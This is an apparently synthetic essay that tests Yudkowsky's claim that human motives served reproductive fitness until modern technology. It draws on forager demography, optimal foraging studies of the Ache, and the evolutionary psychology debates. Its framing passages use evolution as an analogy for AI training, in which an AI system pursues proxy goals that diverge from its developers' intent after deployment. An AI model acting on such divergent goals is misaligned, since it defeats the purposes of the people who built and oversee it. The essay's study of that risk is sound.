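# Did human motives serve reproductive fitness before modern technology?

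## The historical claim and how to test it

Natural selection spreads inherited traits whose bearers leave more descendants than others do. It shaped human bodies, and most biologists accept that it also shaped human appetites and emotions, such as hunger, lust, affection for children and the wish for respect. Whether people who acted on them left many descendants is a question for anthropologists, demographers and historians. The question also matters to the debate over artificial intelligence (AI), because some writers who warn of AI's dangers base part of their argument on a particular answer.

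The best-known version of that answer comes from the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *AGI ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022) lists reasons to expect advanced AI to destroy humanity. In item 15 of the copy hosted by MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Yudkowsky writes that farming did not immediately break people's alignment with reproductive fitness, though it arrived some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans. In Yudkowsky's account, the break came later, "in one very fast burst" of technology that included contraception, when people had also begun to reflect on themselves more and culture had begun to shape more of their behavior.

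AI researchers call a system "aligned" if it pursues what its developers intended. Developers train a system by repeatedly adjusting it toward a better score on some measure. In the comparison with evolution, selection stands for training, fitness for the score, and modern life for deployment, when the system meets conditions it never met in training (a "distribution shift"). If human motives served fitness for tens of thousands of years and then stopped doing so within a few generations, good behaviour in training is poor evidence of good behaviour afterwards. Nate Soares, who wrote a book on AI risk with Yudkowsky, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that slight deviations in a small system under training can become large ones once the system is more capable. His human example was the taste for sugary food.

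So the dates matter. If people's motives reduced the number of descendants they left all along, in camps and villages as well as in modern cities, then those motives served reproductive fitness only loosely from the start, and there was no late, sudden break.

### The terms

Five terms come up throughout the literature on this question.

- *Fitness*, or reproductive success, is the number of descendants a person leaves. Researchers usually measure it as children who survive to a stated age, so a woman who bears seven children and sees four of them reach fifteen has a fitness of four.
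- *Inclusive fitness* is fitness counted through relatives as well as through one's own children, each weighted by relatedness. An aunt whose food saves two nieces from starving adds as much to hers as she would by raising one more daughter.
- A *proxy* is something people want that tended to raise fitness in the past. Sweetness is one, since ripe fruit and honey are rich in energy.
- A *fitness cost* is the shortfall in surviving descendants compared with another course of action open to the same person. A monk who would have raised three children as a farmer pays a cost of three.
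- An *evolutionary mismatch* is a trait that served fitness in past environments and fails to do so in a new one. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl toward the brightest horizon, which used to be the sea and is now often a row of street lamps.

Fitness is also relative. Burger, Lee and Sear (2024), in *Human Evolutionary Demography*, note that three children is a low number where the average is six and a high one where the average is 1.5. Selection acts on how people with a given trait fare on average. One man may die childless because a tree fell on him, whatever his motives, so the evidence has to come from groups.

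### Correlation, optimum and aim

"Did human motives serve fitness?" is really three questions, and each needs its own test.

In the correlation test, a researcher asks whether people who get more of what they strive for leave more surviving descendants. For example, if men strive for social standing, the researcher ranks the men of a village by standing and counts each man's living children. This is the easiest test to run because it requires only a ranking and a census.

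The optimum test is stricter. A pattern of behaviour passes only if no other available pattern would have left more descendants. Options that did not yet exist, such as antibiotics for a Stone Age mother, do not count as available. Researchers cannot observe how many children a person would have had by behaving differently, so they have to estimate the number from a model or from other people who did behave differently. Those people may also differ in other ways.

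The aim test is whether people want descendants as such and give up other goods to have more. The essay *Thou Art Godshatter* describes creatures who would pass it perfectly. They have sex only to reproduce, and they refuse candy once it harms their chances of reproducing. Women past childbearing look after the grandchildren until they themselves become a drain on the family, and then commit suicide. Real people fall well short of this. *A lot of people want kids*, an online companion to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the modern example of sperm banks, which pay their donors, although men who cared above all about spreading their genes would pay the banks.

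The answers can differ, as a hypothetical hunter illustrates. He is the best shot in a camp of foragers, people who live mainly by hunting, gathering and fishing. He spends his days hunting large game, often comes home with nothing, and gives away most of what he kills. The gifts earn him admiration and a healthy young wife, and five of their children survive to adulthood. The other men of the camp, who have less skill and prestige, raise four on average. Higher prestige goes with more surviving children, so his striving passes the correlation test.

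Suppose he had stayed near home, trapping small animals every day and feeding his own household first. Fewer of his children would have died in the lean months, and six would have grown up. His actual behaviour fails the optimum test because it left him with one fewer surviving child. He can still pass the correlation test, which compares him with his rivals rather than with what he could have achieved himself. He was stronger and healthier than the other men, and would probably have raised more children than they did at almost any occupation. To apply the aim test, suppose his uncle explains the arithmetic to him and he keeps hunting giraffe. That would show that he values prestige more than a sixth child.

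Conversely, a couple could pass the optimum test but fail the aim test. They might never think about posterity, yet have as many children as their land can feed because of appetite and habit.

In item 16 of the list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky states that humans do not explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, so he is not claiming that people pass the aim test. His historical claim is about results, but its wording does not specify how good the results had to be. On a weak reading, people who got what they wanted tended to leave more descendants than people who did not, and the correlation test is the right one. On a strong reading, human motives produced close to the most descendants anyone could have managed, and the claim has to pass the optimum test. If the historical record were full of men like the invented hunter, the claim would hold on the weak reading but fail on the strong one.

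Even the weak reading is harder to check than it looks. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, listed seven reasons why matching a trait against numbers of offspring is an inconclusive way to study adaptation. Symons, an anthropologist at Santa Barbara, was arguing with colleagues who counted children in order to learn what the human mind evolved to do. That is a different question from whether motives paid off in a given period, but several of his reasons carry over:

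- A trait and a large family may go together only because both depend on something else, as the hunter's prestige and his children both depended partly on his health.
- A useful response to trouble may go with *few* offspring. If fever fights infection, the animals with the highest fevers will often be the sickest ones, and they may leave fewer young than healthy animals even though the fever helped them.
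- The dead drop out of the count. An anthropologist who interviews successful hunters at fifty does not meet the men whom hunting killed at twenty.
- An effect too small for any study to detect can matter a great deal over thousands of generations.

Chance also makes the claim harder to test. Burger and his co-authors describe an analysis of completed family size in 72 low- and middle-income countries. In 91% of the samples, the variation between individuals was consistent with a Poisson process, in which events occur at random at a fixed average rate. If the same held in the past, much of the difference between a family of three and a family of seven was due to luck rather than wealth or prestige. A single correlation from one village, whether positive or negative, is therefore only weak evidence.

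### Dates

The table gives rough dates for the events the claim depends on. The last column counts generations at 25 years each, because selection acts over generations.

| Event | Approximate date | Generations ago |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest known fossils of *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 years ago | 12,000 |
| Start of the rise of modern humans, in Yudkowsky's account | 50,000 years ago | 2,000 |
| Farming begins in the Near East | 11,000 years ago | 440 |
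| First cities, in southern Mesopotamia | 5,500 years ago | 220 |
| First sustained national decline in fertility, in France | late eighteenth century | 9 or 10 |
| United States approves the contraceptive pill | 1960 | fewer than 3 |

The French decline was an early part of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones. Most populations before it had what demographers call natural fertility, meaning that couples did not stop having children after reaching a chosen number. The term is a little misleading. Page and French explain in *Reconstructing prehistoric demography* that people in a natural-fertility population may well limit births even without modern contraceptives, for example by avoiding sex for a time after a birth, as long as they are not aiming for a particular family size.

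Yudkowsky covers the more than 400 generations between the first farms and the pill in a couple of sentences. He writes that farming did not break alignment "immediately", which leaves open the possibility that it did gradual damage. He doesn't date the burst of technology, and the only invention he names in it is contraception, although the French decline in fertility began more than a century and a half before the pill.

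Symons would date the major environmental change earlier, to the domestication of plants and animals. He calls a species' environment evolutionarily novel as soon as one feature to which the species is adapted moves outside its long-term historic range, even if everything else stays the same. He thinks this must have happened many times, but that domestication was new in setting off a rapid and accelerating change in many of these features at once. This does not contradict Yudkowsky's account, because a motive can keep serving fitness in a changed environment. But it does mean that the search for failures should begin with the first farmers.

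### Limits of the evidence

There are no census records from the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago, and Page and French note that births, deaths and migrations leave little mark on the archaeological record. Researchers therefore turn to foragers whom anthropologists have studied in person: the Hadza of Tanzania, the Ju/'hoansi (also called the !Kung) of the Kalahari, the Ache of Paraguay, the Agta of the Philippines and a few dozen others.

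Recent foragers are not Pleistocene people, and *Human social organization during the Late Pleistocene* (Singh and Glowacki, 2022) describes how far the two may differ. Farmers and states took over the richest land, including river valleys such as the Nile's, and recent foragers live in what was left. Many have also had long contact with neighbouring farmers. The Hadza may have had access to iron for 500 years, and by one estimate the Mbuti of the Congo forest got 60% of their calories through exchange with farmers. Singh and Glowacki argue that some past foragers lived in large, settled and unequal societies with inherited rank, unlike the foragers usually cited as examples.

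Researchers still disagree about how poor the remaining land is. Two studies that used plant growth as a measure of habitat quality found no difference between the lands of recent foragers and those of farmers. But both left out the lands of industrial societies, which include many of the most fertile valleys. Plant growth is also a poor measure of food in a rainforest, where much of the growth is wood.

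Other evidence supports using recent foragers as a guide to the past. *Relatedness within and between Agta residential groups*, a study of camps in the Philippines, found that the Agta resemble the Ache, Hadza and Ju/'hoansi in camp size, where couples live and how closely camp members are related. Groups on different continents would be unlikely to share these features if each were merely a product of its own recent history. In *Human uniqueness*, a comparison of small-scale societies with wild chimpanzees, the researchers concede that today's foragers do not replicate ancestral demography, but judge them the best available reflection of birth and death rates without modern amenities. That seems fair. Recent foragers are decent evidence of how people manage without clinics or the pill, but much weaker evidence of the whole range of past societies. A pattern found among foragers on several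 continents deserves far more trust than one found in a single group.

The numbers are also less reliable than they look in print, for reasons described by Page and French, who have worked with the Agta. Foragers often keep no written records and do not count their ages in years, so fieldworkers have to estimate ages. Populations are perhaps 800 to 1,000 people, so a few chance births or deaths can shift a rate. Visits last only months, and on their first visits Page and French found hardly any teenagers in some camps. The teenagers were away visiting distant camps, where they could find someone to marry who was not a relative, but their absence could have been mistaken for the result of a wave of child deaths some years before.

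Mothers also forget or leave out babies who died early, and in many forager groups only about half of all children reach fifteen. These omissions distort counts of surviving children less than counts of births, since the omitted babies would not be counted as survivors anyway. They most distort figures on infant death, including infanticide.

Motives are even harder to establish, because researchers have to infer them from behavior. Parents who space births four years apart may want each child to thrive, may want to avoid carrying two toddlers when they travel on foot, or may be observing a taboo, and the spacing would be the same in each case. Researchers can distinguish these motives only through choices where having descendants conflicts with something else people value, and for most of the past, the people who made such choices can no longer be asked about them.

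The last difficulty is that the number of surviving children is itself a proxy for what selection acts on, which is descent over many generations. Burger and colleagues point out that two people with the same number of children can differ in fitness because of when they had them. Suppose two women each raise two daughters, one giving birth to them at 20 and the other at 30, and all their female descendants do the same at the same ages. Sixty years after the founders' own births, the newest generation has eight women in the early line and four in the late one. Counting children can also mislead if each extra child lowers the survival or prospects of the others, an idea that demographers and economists call the quantity–quality trade-off. A mother of four well-fed children may have more great-grandchildren than a mother of six hungry ones.

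Bad decades matter as well. Growth rates from fieldwork among recent foragers are orders of magnitude higher than those that archaeologists infer for prehistory. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) argue that the two kinds of rate measure different things, since the archaeological record is too coarse to show the short-run ups and downs that fieldworkers see. The fieldwork rates cannot be projected far into the past, because a population that grew by 1% a year for a thousand years would end up about 21,000 times its starting size. Real forager populations must have grown in some periods and shrunk or crashed in others. In a twenty-year study during a period of growth, the people who have the most children soonest will tend to look most successful, but they may not be the people whose descendants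 survive the next famine.

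## The view that motives served fitness until technology outran them

Yudkowsky and Soares are the best-known proponents of this view today, but most of its parts come from evolutionary psychology, which treats the mind as a set of devices that natural selection built for particular tasks, such as choosing food or recognising kin. On this view, people have always wanted things like sex, food, status and healthy children, and nobody has ever tried to maximise fitness itself. These wants used to produce descendants because of the conditions in which people lived. Technology changed those conditions, and the same wants no longer have the same effect.

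### Rewards first, reasoning later

Yudkowsky gives a full account of the mechanism in *Thou Art Godshatter*. The title refers to how selection's single criterion became "a thousand shards of desire" in human beings. He begins by asking why selection did not produce animals that want only descendants. Selection favours a gene only according to how many copies of it reach later generations, yet people feel no instinctive revulsion at condoms and still enjoy sex when it can't lead to a child.

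His answer depends on the order in which things evolved.

1. For millions of years, animals learned from rewards and could not reason about distant effects. An animal that eats sugary fruit in autumn can store fat, live through the winter, mate in spring and bear young in summer. It understands none of this, and it doesn't need to, so long as the fruit tastes good.
2. Genes that attached pleasure to the right things therefore spread. Animals came to enjoy eating, building nests, scaring off competitors, helping siblings and mating, all of which tended to go with more offspring.
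3. When human ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get these existing pleasures. That took a fairly simple change to the brain, whereas replacing every pleasure with one desire for descendants would have meant rebuilding it.
4. People eventually became good enough at planning to get the pleasure without the offspring, and they invented condoms.

Yudkowsky doesn't rule out a creature that cares only about fitness. He argues that it wouldn't need a separate drive to eat, as long as it knew that starving animals don't breed. But it would need to know much more than that to maximise its fitness. Inclusive fitness is an abstract quantity that depends on shared variation within the species, so a sister counts for half even though, by his figure, humans share 95% of their genes with chimpanzees. Biologists have begun to understand the full range of things that raise reproductive success,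 such as trading favours with non-relatives, only in the last century. An early human who tried to maximise fitness without that knowledge would have done badly. Selection also can't replace an old design with a better one built from scratch, as a programmer can.

In item 21 of the list on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky gives another reason to expect people's abilities to improve without their goals improving too. Events correct false beliefs. A hunter who expects antelope at the wrong waterhole goes hungry and learns to look elsewhere. Nothing similar corrects a goal that merely coincides with fitness for now. Without contraception, a man who wants sex and a man who wants descendants may behave in much the same way and leave the same number of children, in which case selection favours neither. They start to behave differently only when the world changes. Yudkowsky uses this to explain how humans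 became able to land on the Moon while their aims "no longer adhered very well" to fitness, even though selection had for ages "optimized very strictly around this one thing".

The argument works only if the two men would have behaved alike in most situations before modern technology. If they often behaved differently, say because the first man neglected his children to look for new partners, then the gap between desire and fitness existed before the technology did. The mechanism explains why people want proxies and why those proxies can fail in a new environment, but it doesn't establish how well they worked in the old one. That is an empirical question, and Yudkowsky assumes the answer.

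### Executing adaptations

The theory behind this account is older than the worry about AI. Symons developed it along with John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who also worked at Santa Barbara. In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued against colleagues who expected people to behave in whatever way would maximise their fitness in their present surroundings. They thought these colleagues had confused a process with its products, by assuming that because selection can look like a striving for more descendants, each animal strives for them too. In their account, an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits". If its behaviour still raises its fitness, that is because the present happens to resemble the past in the ways those programs depend on.

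Symons went further and argued that the mind could not contain a general rule such as "leave as many offspring as possible". Borrowing an analogy from a colleague, he compared a mind with such a rule to a chess program whose only instruction is to win. The instruction gives the correct goal but doesn't specify which move to make. To play, the program needs rules about pieces and positions, just as an animal needs specific responses to specific things.

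Tooby and Cosmides later summed up the idea by calling organisms "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An essay on Read the Sequences, a site that hosts Yudkowsky's writing, applies the phrase to the taste for chocolate. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* distinguishes the two by arguing that if taste buds tracked fitness, a person on a diet with too many calories and too few vitamins would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers disgusting.

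Tooby and Cosmides's own example is incest avoidance. Children of close relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. In foraging camps, children who spent their first years together were often siblings, so a person could avoid incest by losing sexual interest in childhood companions. Tooby and Cosmides think selection built this response. In Israeli kibbutzim, which are collective settlements, unrelated children grew up together in small groups from a very early age. As adults they showed little sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners. A researcher who assumed that people maximise fitness would have to look for a hidden benefit, and could always invent one, such as that strangers are easier to deceive. Tooby and Cosmides see no need for a hidden benefit, because the old response would still occur in the kibbutzim even though early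 companions there weren't kin.

The kibbutz case shows that a motive can misfire without itself changing, and without a new machine or drug, when a community changes how it looks after its children. The loss of fitness was probably slight, because the young people could marry someone from another group. Since a motive can misfire without greatly reducing fitness, the historical claim needs evidence about the size of the loss.

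On this view, a motive can stop serving fitness when the conditions relevant to it change, even if the rest of the environment stays the same. Tooby and Cosmides define the ancestral environment as a statistical composite of the conditions that affected a given trait, weighted by how often they occurred and how much they mattered to fitness, so each trait has its own. Hagen, in *Controversies surrounding evolutionary psychology*, illustrates this with the ruffed grouse, a woodland bird whose feathers hide it from hawks and foxes. If the forest changes colour, the feathers stop hiding the bird, but its lungs work as well as before.

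Hagen concludes that most of modern life still resembles the ancestral environment. Language, pregnancy, friendship and parental feeling all work much as they used to, and the species is not dying out. This fits poorly with Yudkowsky's statement in item 15 that a great many assumptions behind human alignment broke at the same time, but it is less of a problem for Yudkowsky's argument than it looks. If a desire for sex was responsible for most births, then breaking only the link between sex and pregnancy could cause most of the mismatch between motives and fitness.

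A harder problem is that selection need not maximise fitness, even in an unchanging environment. Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation as a design that spread its own genes better than the alternatives present in the population at the time. Selection could not favour a better design that no ancestor had. A motive can therefore be an adaptation and still leave its bearers with far fewer descendants than they could have had. Yudkowsky writes that selection optimised humans strictly for fitness. He describes the criterion correctly, but the theory he relies on gives no reason to expect that the results were close to the maximum. On theory alone, the weak reading of the historical claim is plausible, but the strong reading is doubtful.

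### What changed, and when

In *Against Nature*, an essay for Discover magazine, the psychologist Steven Pinker writes that by making people enjoy health, sex, friends and children, genes gained a good chance of being passed on in the environment where humans evolved. He disputes a reviewer's claim that birds that mate outside the pair usually aim to make babies, while human adulterers usually try to avoid them. Pinker points out that birds don't know sex leads to babies. They want sex, as adulterers do, but adulterers can have it without conceiving.

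Pinker then describes what each desire was good for before modern life. Without photographs, an image of an attractive body could come only from an attractive body. Food could hardly be too sweet or too fatty when lean years were never far off. Most importantly for the historical claim, he writes that children were difficult to postpone before effective contraception, and that people could convert status and wealth into more and healthier children. He presents this last point as background and offers no data for it in the essay. It is the claim that the correlation test examines, and anthropologists have since put a good deal of work into checking it.

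Proponents of this view disagree about when the mismatch began. Pinker calls agricultural civilisations "brand-new" along with industrial ones, so on his account farmers already lived in conditions that their minds did not fit. His examples of behaviour that defeats reproduction include vows of celibacy, which are far older than mass-produced condoms. Symons dates the great acceleration to domestication, but he also describes foragers who were harmed by two new crops. Among the Efe of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, who had recently acquired tobacco and cannabis, some people would walk four and a half hours to a village, work there for two hours and walk back the same day for a supply that lasted twelve hours. The men who smoked tended to be poorer, and poorer men were less likely to find wives.

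Longman and Shaw (2025) make the most recent scientific case for a late date in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*. They propose that over the last 200 to 300 years industry has changed human surroundings faster than human bodies can adapt, and that this may be lowering fitness. Only eight or nine generations have passed since the Industrial Revolution began, too few for strong genetic signs to appear. The ability to digest milk as an adult, by comparison, took thousands of years to become widespread. So they look instead for damage to four functions that survival and reproduction depend on: fertility, immunity, thinking, and physical strength and endurance.

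Longman and Shaw's evidence on fertility is the most relevant here. They report that sperm concentration fell by 51.6% between 1973 and 2018 and link the fall to rising air pollution. They also cite a meta-analysis of 20 studies that connects two classes of insecticide with lower sperm concentration. The evidence for other parts of their case is weaker. One of the immunity experiments they rely on had a sample of 12, and in some of the experiments on thinking, people walked for less than an hour in a city or a forest. Longman and Shaw call their idea a hypothesis and ask for studies in which people spend days in each setting. *Outpaced by industry* (2026), a follow-up from Shaw and colleagues, reports that industrial environments reduce endurance.

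This research supports a late date for harm to bodies but provides very little evidence about motives. It also weakens one piece of evidence for the view. Two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries where women have too few children to replace the population, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat falling birth rates as a sign that human desires no longer serve reproduction. But if pollution makes conception harder, some of the decline would have happened even among couples who wanted as many children as ever. Longman and Shaw acknowledge other causes, including contraception, later childbearing and women's education, but don't work out how much each contributes. They also don't count surviving children, and the world's population has grown roughly eightfold since 1800, largely because far fewer children die. They agree with Yudkowsky about farming, noting that it may have spread because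 it helped people reproduce.

Any claim of mismatch also needs a baseline. According to *Applying an evolutionary mismatch framework to understand disease susceptibility*, a 2023 review, researchers should first check that the problem is more common or more severe in the new environment than in one that resembles the ancestral environment, and small subsistence societies are the best available stand-in for the latter. The review is about disease, but the same rule applies to motives. A low birth rate in Seoul or Milan can't by itself show that motives stopped serving fitness only recently. One also has to know how often people's desires left them with fewer descendants before there were factories or clinics.

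### The tyrants

In the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue against the idea that humans are "aligned" with natural selection because many people want children. They observe that most tyrants in history did not even try to use their power to have thousands of children. A few paragraphs later, they write that the proxies people care about have "recently" come untethered from fitness, on the timescale of evolution. The observation about tyrants is awkward for this claim, because most of them lived before modern technology. If they could have left a vast number of descendants and didn't care to, then people were already not pursuing fitness long before the supposed break.

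The companion page gives no figures for this, and thousands of children would be hard for any man to father, since even 2,000 in forty years means about one a week. But the same point would hold if a ruler could have had two hundred children and was content with twenty.

Failing the aim test does not refute the view, because its historical claim is about the results of people's motives. Tooby and Cosmides deny as firmly as Yudkowsky does that people ever had fitness as a goal. Symons objects even to saying that modern behaviour has gone "off track", because he holds that nothing inside people ever directed them to maximise fitness. On this reading, the tyrants had ordinary human wants, and when Yudkowsky writes that human aims "no longer" adhere to fitness, he should be taken to mean the results of those aims.

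Yudkowsky and Soares's other main example fits this reading well. They imagine a treatment that replaces the DNA in every cell with different molecular machinery, makes the patient immune to all illness and leaves the personality unchanged. They expect that many parents would be thrilled to get it for their children and that it would eventually become ubiquitous. A parent who cared about passing on genes would refuse, since the treatment destroys every copy in the child. This is a believable guess about how people would react. If it is right, parents today are already indifferent to passing on their genes, and the technology would only give them a chance to act on that indifference. There is no reason to think that Stone Age parents were different.

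However, the tyrants are also evidence about results. A king with guards, granaries and hundreds of women under his control could have raised far more children than he did without any new technology. Like the invented hunter, he may pass the correlation test, since a king with thirty surviving children is well ahead of a ploughman with three. But he fails the optimum test, centuries before the pill, so his case counts against only the strong reading of the historical claim.

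A defender could answer that rulers were a tiny minority, and that for nearly everyone else sex led to children whether they wanted them or not. That is a fair reply about averages. But power gave a few people the wide choice of ways to satisfy their desires that technology later gave to many, and if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most of those few did not choose the way that left the most descendants. This suggests that the gap between desire and fitness depends on how much choice people have. If so, the gap should have opened gradually, among the rich before the poor, and wherever people could avoid births by any method. Early examples would include noblemen's daughters in convents and married couples who kept their families small before anyone could buy a reliable contraceptive.

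## The view that people adjust their behaviour to serve fitness

More choice need not reduce the number of descendants people leave, because they might use it to find out what works best where they live. Their behaviour would then stay close to the fitness optimum even as conditions changed. Human behavioural ecology, a branch of anthropology that uses methods from the study of animals, starts from roughly this expectation. In this view, desert people and rainforest people behave differently because different behaviour serves fitness in each place, and anyone who moved from one to the other would adjust.

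Gibson and Lawson (2015), in *Applying Evolutionary Anthropology*, stress that evolutionary anthropologists do not expect people to calculate fitness, consciously or unconsciously. People pursue proxies such as status, safety and sexual partners, and they adjust how they do so to local costs and benefits. Evolutionary psychologists, who hold that people carry out inherited responses, could accept most of that. They disagree with behavioural ecologists about how well people cope with conditions that none of their ancestors met, and Gibson and Lawson report that behavioural ecologists have not settled this among themselves.

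If people adjust well to different conditions, the strong reading of the historical claim looks plausible for most of the past, because behaviour would have been close to optimal for fitness in both camps and villages. But it is then harder to explain why contraception would have stopped people's motives from serving fitness.

### The method

Behavioural ecologists first list what people could do in a given situation, such as which foods they could go after. They then choose a measure of benefit. The number of surviving children would be ideal, but nobody can measure how one afternoon's work changes it, so researchers often use a stand-in such as calories gained per hour. Finally, they calculate which option would score highest on this measure and compare it with what people do.

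Optimal foraging theory applies this method to the search for food. Its simplest version, the optimal diet model, describes a forager who comes across foods at random and must decide each time whether to take the food or keep looking. Suppose a hunter needs five hours on average to find a wild pig and one more to kill and butcher it. The pig yields 6,000 calories, so he gets 1,000 calories an hour. While searching, he sees a small bird that he could catch and pluck in twelve minutes for 100 calories, a rate of 500 an hour. He should leave it, because twelve minutes of pig hunting yield 200 calories on average. If pigs become so rare that finding one takes nineteen hours, his rate from hunting pigs alone drops to 300 an hour, and he should take the bird.

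In general, the forager does best by taking any food whose return, counted from when he finds it, is higher than his overall return including searching. So whether he should eat birds depends on how common pigs are, not on how common birds are.

New technology can broaden or narrow a diet. Gibson and Lawson describe Cree-Ojibwa hunters in northern Canada who began to hunt more kinds of animal when they got firearms, which made kills faster and more reliable. When snowmobiles later cut the time needed to find game, the hunters narrowed their hunting to one or two species.

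### Food choice among the Ache

In *Why Hunters Gather* (1982), Hawkes, Hill and O'Connell tested the model on the Ache of Paraguay. By 1980 many Ache lived and grew crops at a Catholic mission, but they still went into the forest for days or weeks at a time. The researchers joined seven of these trips. Hawkes stayed with the women and Hill with the men, and they weighed food and timed the work. The foragers brought in about 3,600 calories per person per day, 80% of them from game. The average was this high partly because the parties included many men and few children.

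The researchers wanted to know why people who hunted so well also gathered plants. Insurance against failed hunts, a common explanation, does not seem to have been the reason, since the amount the Ache gathered over 61 days was not correlated with how much meat they had (r = −0.04). Under the optimal diet model, a forager should stop for a plant whenever gathering it yields more calories per hour than walking on. On the seven trips, the Ache obtained about 870 calories per hour of work overall, and each of the 16 foods they took returned more than that once they had found it.

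In *Foraging Decisions Among Aché Hunter-Gatherers*, Hill, Kaplan and colleagues (1987) repeated the test on nine more trips, and 25 of 26 foods passed. The exception was a bamboo grub, which is rich in fat.

These counts are less decisive than they look. The overall rate includes search time and the rate for each food does not, so the foods were bound to exceed the overall rate on average, though not in every case. Also, nobody measured the returns from the hundreds of small fruits, birds and insects that the Ache ignored. The researchers only expected those returns to be poor.

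Shotguns provided a better test. They raised the men's overall returns so much that stopping for a monkey or a small bird would have lowered those returns, and men with guns ignored both. Among the Cree-Ojibwa, however, guns had widened the diet. Both results fit the model, because a gun raises the return on particular animals as well as the overall rate, and either effect can be larger. This is not a problem if researchers measure the rates first, but without those measurements the model could easily explain either result after the fact.

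The men's work was harder to explain. They hunted about seven hours a day for 1,340 calories an hour, and Hill and colleagues estimated that the men could have got 2,630 by cutting palms for starch and shoots. Later measurements narrowed the gap, with roughly 1,050 calories an hour for palm starch and 830 for hunting. Hill and his colleagues proposed that protein and fat make a calorie of meat worth more than a calorie of starch. They cited Pygmy foragers who received about four and a half calories of cassava for every calorie of meat they traded to farmers. They also considered that men might hunt to attract women. But they admitted that they arrived at their explanations partly by looking at the Ache data, so the same data can't confirm those explanations. In their view, a study can refute a particular model but can't show that an animal is *not* foraging optimally, because any of the model's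 many assumptions might be wrong.

The Ache results do show that people can be very good at getting food for little effort, even with a weapon their ancestors never had. Hawkes, O'Connell and colleagues (1985), in *How Much Is Enough?*, also used Ache data to argue against the popular idea that foragers need little and stop once they have it. But someone who likes rich food and hates wasted work would make the same choices without thinking about leaving descendants, so the results have no bearing on the aim test.

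They also don't show whether people pass the optimum test, which counts surviving children. Calories matter to fitness, and heavier Ache women tended to be more fertile. But a man can choose the best food on every foraging trip and still have fewer surviving children than he could, because he forages on too many days or gives away too much of what he kills.

A study from Ethiopia comes closer to measuring fitness. Gibson and colleagues followed about 2,000 households in Arsi Oromo villages over 15 years, while new taps spared some of the women the work of carrying water. Where taps arrived, women gave birth more often and more of their children survived, but more children were also malnourished. That is consistent with the theory, which predicts that people will have many descendants but not that those descendants will be healthy. This new technology raised fitness, apparently by leaving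 women with more energy. Women's bodies can put off reproduction when energy is short, so the women need not have wanted larger families to have had more children.

### The dispute of 1990

Around 1990, behavioural ecologists and evolutionary psychologists argued in the journal *Ethology and Sociobiology* over whether counting people's children shows anything about what selection designed the mind to do. The zoologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologists William Irons and Paul Turke took one side, and Symons, Tooby and Cosmides took the other.

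Alexander (1990) argued that selection must have shaped how people learn as well as the ability to learn, so that they tend to make decisions that suit their circumstances. His main example was kin recognition. Children aren't born knowing who their aunts are, but they learn it and can then favour their relatives. If learning generally works like this, behaviour people learn from their culture should still tend to raise fitness, and counting children is a reasonable way to check. Irons had earlier proposed that people strive for whatever their culture counts as success, and that such success usually brings more children. Critics of Turke's *Which Humans Behave Adaptively, and Why Does It Matter?* complained that he began by looking for design in the mind but ended by matching behaviour with fitness.

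Symons replied that a trait can be adaptive without being an adaptation. A trait is adaptive if it raises fitness now, but it is an adaptation only if selection designed it for a specific function in the past. An allergy to latex might give a man more children today, but selection didn't design it for that. If Tooby and Cosmides are right, the lack of sexual interest between kibbutz children is the reverse case, an adaptation that did nothing for fitness in the kibbutz. Symons also pointed out that an observer can divide an organism into traits in infinitely many ways. The number of cows a man owns could count as a trait, and it may correlate with the number of his children, but it would be odd to look for a part of the mind that selection built for owning cows.

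This is a convincing argument about design, but the historical question is whether people's motives actually served their reproductive fitness, and answering it requires counting their children.

The two sides also differ on how well people should cope with new conditions. If Alexander is right about learning, people should manage fairly well in surroundings unlike those of their ancestors. The Ache adjusted well to shotguns, but hunters have always had to weigh one animal against another, and the gun only changed the returns from each. Contraception created a new situation by letting people have sex while avoiding pregnancy. Burger and colleagues, who want demographers to make more use of evolutionary theory, call the fertility decisions late in the demographic transition "clearly non-fitness maximizing". They add that researchers know very little about how fitness itself changed during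 the transition, because few have measured it properly over a long period.

### "Evolution solved alignment"

Some participants in the AI debate go further than the behavioural ecologists and treat human evolution as a success. The best-known example is Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), a reply to the argument that human evolution is a warning about AI. Cannell treats evolution as an optimiser whose score is something like the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts the human score above 10,000.

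Cannell thinks failure would have meant a score near zero. If intelligent species tended to become too clever to reproduce, archaeologists should have found the ruins of cities built by dinosaurs or elephants, and as far as he knows they haven't. He doesn't see it as a problem that most people never aim at fitness, because he thinks a mind built to do so would probably have worked badly. Humans instead have several overlapping drives, which can fail in many individuals without endangering the species. He adds that people have known about contraception for thousands of years, which would make it an odd cause of a sudden break.

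Cannell also believes that some people in the past pursued something like fitness on purpose. He cites the command to be fruitful and multiply, and "the nobility of old, with all their talk of bloodlines and legacies". If he is right, these people came close to passing the aim test, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that most tyrants did not try to have thousands of children. But his only evidence is what people said, and a man can care about his bloodline without wanting many descendants. A duke with one healthy son and an undivided estate may feel he has secured his line. If he wanted as many descendants as possible, he would keep having children and help the younger ones marry too. To support Cannell's claim, historians would have to find nobles who did this at the expense of the estate.

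Commenters on the essay objected to the score. One imagined a gene whose carriers have slightly more children than other people, although each copy slightly lowers *everyone's* number of children. The gene spreads, even if the population then dies out. A gene with the opposite effects disappears, although it would have made the population larger. Selection within a species therefore favours genes that increase their own share of the population, whether or not the population grows. Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, and that humans are a success by any reasonable measure. The commenter replied that selection between species is far weaker than selection within them.

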